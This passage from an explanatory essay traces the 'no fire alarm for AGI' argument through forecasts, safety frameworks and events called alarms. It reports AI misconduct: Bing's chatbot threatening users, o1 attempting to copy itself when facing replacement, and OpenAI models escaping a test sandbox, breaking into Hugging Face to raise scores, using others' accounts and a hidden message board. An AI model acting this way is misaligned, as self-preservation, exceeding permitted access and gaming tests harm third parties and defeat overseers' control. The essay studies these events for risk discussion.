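Garrabrant's example of the twenty-sided die shows what such changes would look like if AI progress gave no warning. Let *E* be the expected number of rolls until a 1 appears. The player makes one roll and, 19 times out of 20, is back at the start, so *E* = 1 + (19/20)*E*, which gives *E* = 20. The equation doesn't depend on how many rolls have already failed, so the expected wait stays at 20 rolls after each failure.

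The expected *finishing time* does change. Before the first roll, it is roll 20. If the first roll fails, it becomes roll 21, and it moves one roll later with each further failure until a 1 comes up. The player is making no mistake, because before the first roll the 95% chance of a one-roll delay balances the 5% chance of finishing immediately: 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 1 = 20.

Other processes show visible progress toward their end. Suppose the game ends only when the player has rolled five 1s on a 20-sided die, and everyone can count them. The expected wait starts at 100 rolls and drops by 20 with each 1. If instead nobody knows how many sides the die has, a long run of failures suggests that it has many, and the expected wait should lengthen. Yudkowsky thought AI was like a game in which nobody knows how many 1s are needed.

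Actual forecast dates have stayed about the same or moved earlier, unlike the die's finishing date, which would have moved a year later every year. AI researchers' 50% date for machines beating people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues found that it had moved to 2047 one year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* covers five kinds of expert and concludes that every group has shortened its estimates, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

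So there have been traces, and people have responded to them, though perhaps too slowly. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way their forecast will next move, but for several years the direction has been fairly easy to predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Forecasts for 2025 alone did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

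Estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts surveyed that spring. The experts were asked for the year in which most of them would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they do so before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. They were therefore forecasting something close to Yudkowsky's alarm, and agreement could come some time after AGI itself.

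Forecasters' recent accuracy does not settle whose AGI timeline to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted 2025 AI progress about equally well. This supports Mowshowitz's point that long-range views need not rest on short-range ones, and Yudkowsky's remark that if some people can predict the timing, nobody else knows to listen to them.

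### What the late sceptics were supposed to say

Yudkowsky imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In the 2023 survey, writing a machine learning paper was one of the few tasks that researchers expected to be more than ten years away.

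Yudkowsky offered the sceptics' lines as an illustration, so it would be unfair to treat them as a forecast of which abilities come last. But he said that an AI that seems smart in conversation would more or less be an AGI already. Some years later, a reader of the essay wrote that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was an AGI or the impression was wrong. Leading scientists had said that seeming smart in conversation was what would convince them. Machines have been able to do this for years, but the experts' median forecast is still 2050.

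### Canaries and scenarios

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of signs in *How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. His list included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He ruled out the full Turing test because it would be too late by the time a machine passed it. He thought that once one of the signs on his list appeared, there would still be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must not do.

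One reader replied that Etzioni's argument depends on that "ample time", for which he had given little support. Someone who expects only a short gap between the canaries and AGI should worry well before any canary dies. The reader also noted that companies could have the abilities without deploying them, so outsiders would not know. It is also not always clear whether a canary has died. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities but cannot go everywhere a human driver can. Winograd schemas are a limited Turing test of the kind Etzioni had in mind, and programs had beaten them the year before he wrote.

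In 2021 a writer on LessWrong tried putting numbers on such signs. The writer defined a fire alarm as roughly anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a well-known book on alignment, did at the time. The list ran to more than a dozen scenarios, which could overlap, including these:

| Scenario | Chance of a real alarm | Chance of something else |
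|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and employees misbehave conspicuously | 30% | 30% that it gets publicity but causes no clear alarm |
| Venture capitalists put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15% that it is a false alarm |
| A company spends around $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% | 10% that it is a false alarm |
| Leading experts come to agree on the danger | 15% | – |
| Self-rewriting malware gets out of hand | 10% | 60% that attacks happen and nobody focuses on AI |

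The writer admitted to making the numbers up. They are still useful because they separate an event from the reaction to it, and in the malware case the writer thought the event much more likely than the alarm. One can also check whether the definition has been met. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is a large share, but far below 90%.

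### Agreeing on the response first

Grace concluded from her criticism of the analogy that anyone who thinks fire alarms matter should make some. She proposed choosing benchmarks that leave little to personal judgment, before anyone has a stake in the result. Respected bodies should then agree on what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow, and somebody should publish how far away the benchmarks are. The measure "needn't be accurate at all", she wrote, provided that people accept it beforehand. She also suggested giving someone in each company a fire warden's authority to halt a project.

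Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, made a similar proposal in 2023. In *AI safety*, he asked for "clear articulation of fire alarms" together with the responses to them. This would give people a plan, something definite to forecast, and something to test a model for before release. Two of the events on his list had already happened, as students had used chatbots to cheat and a depressed person had died by suicide after talking to one. The list also included fraud by impersonation, mass-produced propaganda and help for terrorists making weapons.

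These are signs of harm and are weak evidence of how near AGI is. One reader of the post made this point by replacing "chatbot" with "Internet" throughout the list. Another recalled that people had once expected the first death caused by a self-driving car to end the whole project, and it had not. Aaronson also asked his readers what companies and governments should do when an alarm went off, which left the harder half of the proposal open. Without a planned response, an alarm is only a prediction that something bad will happen.

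AI companies have gone further, with safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that must be in place when a model has them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for biological and chemical weapons, for hacking, and for AI that improves itself. Self-improvement comes closest to a sign of AGI. In that category, a model counts as High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to count as Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

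Even careful forecasters find it hard to say where such a line falls. The AI Futures Project, a research group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It relied on the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers, which is close to what someone would have to judge to apply OpenAI's threshold.

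A threshold with an agreed response therefore moves the dispute to whether a model has crossed it. This is still an improvement, because no one has the authority to settle whether AGI is near, but a company can appoint someone to judge whether a model meets its definition and decide beforehand what to do in case of doubt. Anthropic followed this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic could act before the argument about the evidence was settled, and in that respect the threshold worked as Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does.

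The alarm worked inside one company, however, and companies can change the rules that bind them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its own policy with one that no longer promised to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Yudkowsky objected that no sign would bind everybody, and a rule that each company can rewrite does not meet that objection. Governments or a treaty could in principle bind all the companies to such a rule. Even then, crossing the threshold would not show how many years were left before AGI, which Yudkowsky had asked anyone proposing an alarm to specify.

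## Which events have been called "the fire alarm", and what followed?

Yudkowsky wrote that AGI had no fire alarm, but people have since called a series of events "the fire alarm". Some used the term as he did, for an event that creates common knowledge. Others used it for an event that changed their own minds, or for a warning that a movement's leaders can choose to give.

### Covid and the models of 2022

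In an early use of the argument, the blogger Jacob Falkovich retold the smoke experiment in his late February 2020 post *Seeing the Smoke*, urging readers to prepare for Covid even though the people around them still looked calm. Within about three weeks, governments were closing schools and borders, and nobody needed an excuse to stay at home. The argument over Covid ended quickly because cases were doubling every few days and anyone could follow the count, but AI has no comparable count that everybody accepts.

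In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In response, a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the work on AI risk, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The user put the chance of AGI within three to seven years at over 30%.

This made the alarm a decision rather than an event. The idea makes some sense, because real buildings have alarm handles that anyone can pull, and an announcement by trusted leaders could create common knowledge among their followers. But one reader asked who would pull the handle. The obvious candidate was Holden Karnofsky, who helped run a large foundation but whose wife was president of the AI company Anthropic.

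Other readers objected that the post contained no plan, so the movement would use up its credibility and gain nothing. One feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed rules. The user had argued that nobody would lose credibility by crying wolf, since AI would obviously change society within a few years anyway. A critic replied that many things change society, that changing society is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that the post named no event that could prove it wrong. The user withdrew the call within days.

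Three years later a commenter declared that the post had been right and its critics wrong, adding that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, though the gap was more than seven months. Nobody can score the forecast yet, because its three-to-seven-year window runs from April 2025 to April 2029, and a single outcome would be weak evidence about a 30% estimate anyway. But forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, and the estimate looks less eccentric now than it did to most of its first readers.

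In another LessWrong discussion in 2022, a user asked what readers' "fire alarm" would be for an AI whose welfare matters morally. A commenter answered in capital letters that there are no fire alarms, because a fire alarm creates common knowledge and no consensus on AI's moral value was coming. The user replied that an event can be an alarm for a small group and mean little to everyone else. The commenter then said the question seemed to be just "What would cause you to believe X?" under a confusing name.

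Both had a point. A person can become convinced without telling anyone, so a change of mind is not an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires common knowledge. But common knowledge can exist within one forum, profession or company.

### ChatGPT and Bing

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, has a better claim to being the fire alarm than the models released that spring. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a reference page written by volunteers and specialists, says some people thought the release had *some* of the characteristics of an alarm. It made the public aware of what AI could do, and AI safety then received much more attention. People who had worried in private could now mention AI in ordinary conversation and be understood, though they could not assume that anyone else thought AGI was near.

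The boldest claim came three months later, after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, also called Sydney, threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* (2023), a LessWrong post, described it as far more intelligent than ChatGPT and guessed that it ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which Microsoft soon confirmed. The post also raised the concern that a childish, emotional character would be good at manipulating people.

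The post stayed close to Yudkowsky's original meaning. Its writer claimed to have no status to lose and so volunteered to panic while everyone else was calm, hoping to start a "respectability cascade". One reader was grateful that they hadn't had to write the post themselves.

The main reply was that Bing had performed about as well as one should expect of GPT-4, that it was frightening only in expected ways, and that nobody could use it to explain clearly to an outsider why AI might threaten human survival. A second reader answered that even an expected result should increase worry, unless one had been certain of it.

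An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose two people agree that the chance of AGI within ten years is 30% if bigger models keep improving and 5% if they stall. One is 80% sure that the improvement will continue, so their overall estimate is 25% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5). The other is only 40% sure, so theirs is 15%. When the next model turns out to be much better, both move to 30%, which is a small change for the first person but double the second person's estimate. The same chatbot can therefore shock a newcomer but barely surprise someone who has followed AI for years. A third reader made a similar point, saying that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people finally heard it when Bing came out.

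The effects were modest. Mowshowitz (2023) reported in *AI #1* that some people who had not been alarmed before now were. Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day. This stopped the strangest exchanges, but many users complained that it had spoiled the fun.

### Two public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. No leading company paused.

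That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

This statement partly served as a fire alarm. Anyone who worried about extinction could now cite the people building the technology, and everyone knew that others had seen the names too. But the signatories had not agreed on a date or a response. Signing did not stop anyone from building more powerful models, and several signatories continued to do so.

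### Warning shots

By this time people were also talking about "warning shots", and many used the two phrases interchangeably. AISafety.info uses "warning shot" for dangerous behaviour, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, and "fire alarm" for a sign of how capable AI has become, which need not involve misbehaviour. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow, but there was no such agreement when AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

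Definitions of a warning shot also vary in how much damage they require. EA Forum's *Warning shot* (2023) reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about later ones. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* says that some people use the term this way and that others include any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even if somebody stops the AI before it does harm.

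The more important difference is that a warning shot is evidence, like the smoke in Yudkowsky's essay. It becomes a fire alarm only if people can see that others have drawn the same conclusion from it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, doubted that people would manage even the first step. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern (2024) argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens, so people can disagree about whether an event was a warning shot or a minor bug. An AI's early attempts at manipulation will look clumsy and even adorable, as Bing's threats did once users knew that it could not carry them out. Companies patch each failure, and people get used to the failures and argue from the lack of harm that there was never any danger. Gwern compared this to industrial accidents, where investigators always find earlier near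 misses that staff had learned to ignore.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in December 2024, after testers found that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to copy itself elsewhere when information in the test indicated that it was about to be replaced. He said that when people first hear of such a thing, special conditions let them dismiss it, and by the second time they are already used to ignoring it. False alarms in airports and tower blocks also teach people to ignore warnings, but the warnings here need not be false.

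Gwern's argument works best against people who say they will worry after a warning shot but never say what one would look like. It does not show that recognizing one is impossible, and someone who defines a warning shot in writing beforehand can be held to that definition.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest test so far came on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. During a cybersecurity test, they had left the closed environment in which OpenAI was running it and broken into Hugging Face for material that would help them score higher. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident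 and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) describes it as the most severe activity of this kind the company has found from its models.

The models also used other people's accounts on four outside services. In the 2023 argument about Bing, the main sceptic, when asked what would show that AGI had arrived, had suggested a deceptive, far-sighted model that could do something like acquire resources on the internet entirely on its own. The incident met at least part of that test, but it did not lead to agreement that AGI had arrived or was close.

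Journalists called the incident a "warning shot" almost at once. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after the disclosure, and Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported in August that OpenAI was using the term too. The term fits in the broad sense, since the harm was small and clearly could have been larger. An OpenAI staff member told Booth that the incident looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

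In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a programmer lists several reasons for pulling a "personal fire alarm", more than three years after first considering it. An employer had told the programmer to stop writing code by hand. A developer had partly withheld a model because of its dangerous abilities. An AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and OpenAI's models had escaped. Robots at that year's RoboCup football tournament also looked, for the first time, as if they could share a pitch with toddlers.

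The programmer planned to quadruple some modest donations and perhaps start a local campaign group. The "alarm" here was a private decision, but the programmer announced it publicly because there would probably be no natural moment for everyone to act together, and others might follow. The post received a recommendation to take an online course and a "Good luck!"

*The Drill* (2026) compares the partial withholding of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that spring to a fire drill rather than an alarm. A drill tests whether people can find the exits and whether the doors open. The essay's complaint is that the scare passed, the experts reassured everyone, and hardly anyone noticed that the exits were being bricked up in the meantime. This extension of the metaphor is useful because an alarm doesn't help people who have no way out.

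Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky in 2017 that there would be no alarm, but he subtitled his late July 2026 roundup, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Hearing The Fire Alarm" (Mowshowitz, 2026). The roundup does not explain the phrase, and much of it is about people who had heard nothing.

### An alarm among the companies

A letter by AI workers came closer to what Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm than the incident did. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed after publication. OpenAI endorsed the letter, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not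 signed it.

Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, according to whom everyone at these companies thinks AI may soon become very dangerous, but each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would carry on. If every company would stop provided that the others did, their position is much easier than it looks, but only once they know this about one another. Hashim thinks the letter was mainly meant to create that common knowledge. Alexander adds that it also showed every employee that the people at the top now accepted support for a slowdown.

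The parallel with the smoky room is close but not exact. Any of the students could have left alone without risking much. A company that stops alone may lose staff, investors and influence, so learning that others are willing to stop does not make it safe to go first. The companies need an enforceable agreement, but the signatories asked only for work on the tools it would require. Chinese companies, whose willingness matters as much, were not part of the letter. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the letter too little, too late.

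It is also unclear how much the incident had to do with the letter, since campaigners had been working towards one for some time. But Altman said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", that OpenAI had paused training, and that it might be necessary to pace AI development. Alexander could not understand the surprise, because writers on AI risk had predicted exactly this kind of event for years. He noted that Yudkowsky tends to respond to such events by saying something like he has imagined living through them so often that they no longer affect him.

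Alexander drew some hope from the late converts, since people who ignore a problem until it begins may at least pay attention then. An earlier episode at OpenAI is less encouraging. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees were willing to look alarmed, but this made no difference because the executives had other reasons not to act.

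### Did everyone hear it?

The response outside the companies was uneven. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut their models down, and one of its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. Two other members introduced a broader bill on safety frameworks and incident reports. But when Altman visited Congress the following week and reporters asked whether the incident had come up in his meetings, he said "not really".

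Commentators disagreed about what had happened and what it meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little damage the models had done. Alexander answered that the first clouds of a hurricane bring only light rain. His analogy is partly fair, but it relies on people knowing how hurricanes develop, whereas how AI will develop is in dispute.

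Some people who take the danger seriously also had doubts. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had never given some of the models involved any alignment training, in which case their behaviour would not show that such training fails. He warned worried people not to overclaim and look foolish later. On 25 July, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period of runaway technological change. The academics Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Both sides had seen the same month's events and could still disagree publicly, without embarrassment, about how far AI had come.

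Concern kept growing. In August, after it emerged that OpenAI's models had for months been able to use a kind of shared message board, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) said that many people had become far more alarmed. In September he described a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden an opinion discover that others share it and start to say so. His *AI #185* (2026) reported that people were finally admitting they thought AI might well kill everyone, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, with a public warning, had greatly accelerated the cascade. That week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

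A preference cascade is the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, so if Mowshowitz was right, something was having the social effect of a fire alarm. But his "everyone" consists largely of people who follow AI closely, and they were admitting that AI is dangerous, not agreeing that AGI is near. An ordinary opinion poll could not establish how far the cascade had spread, because it records only people's own views. To detect common knowledge, a pollster would also have to ask people what they believe most others think.

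### What set off the worry

Yudkowsky expected any general panic to start with something like a Hollywood film and to focus on trivial dangers. The reaction to Bing in 2023 fits that prediction fairly well, because a chatbot's declarations of love and empty threats frightened people more than its abilities did. The 2026 alarm is a poor fit because it followed a real loss of control and a warning from inside a leading company, and the people who signed the letter were worried about the right danger.

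The wider public's behaviour may fit his prediction better. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) reports nationwide protests in July against data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may kill everyone, complained that people oppose data centres almost entirely for the wrong reasons, and quoted a remark that protesters talk about water and farmland instead of extinction. Water and farmland are reasonable concerns for neighbours, but they have little to do with AGI.

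That summer, Sanders compared the warnings about AI to those in *Don't Look Up*, a Hollywood film in which scientists fail to interest the world in an approaching comet. He was already worried and used the film to explain why.
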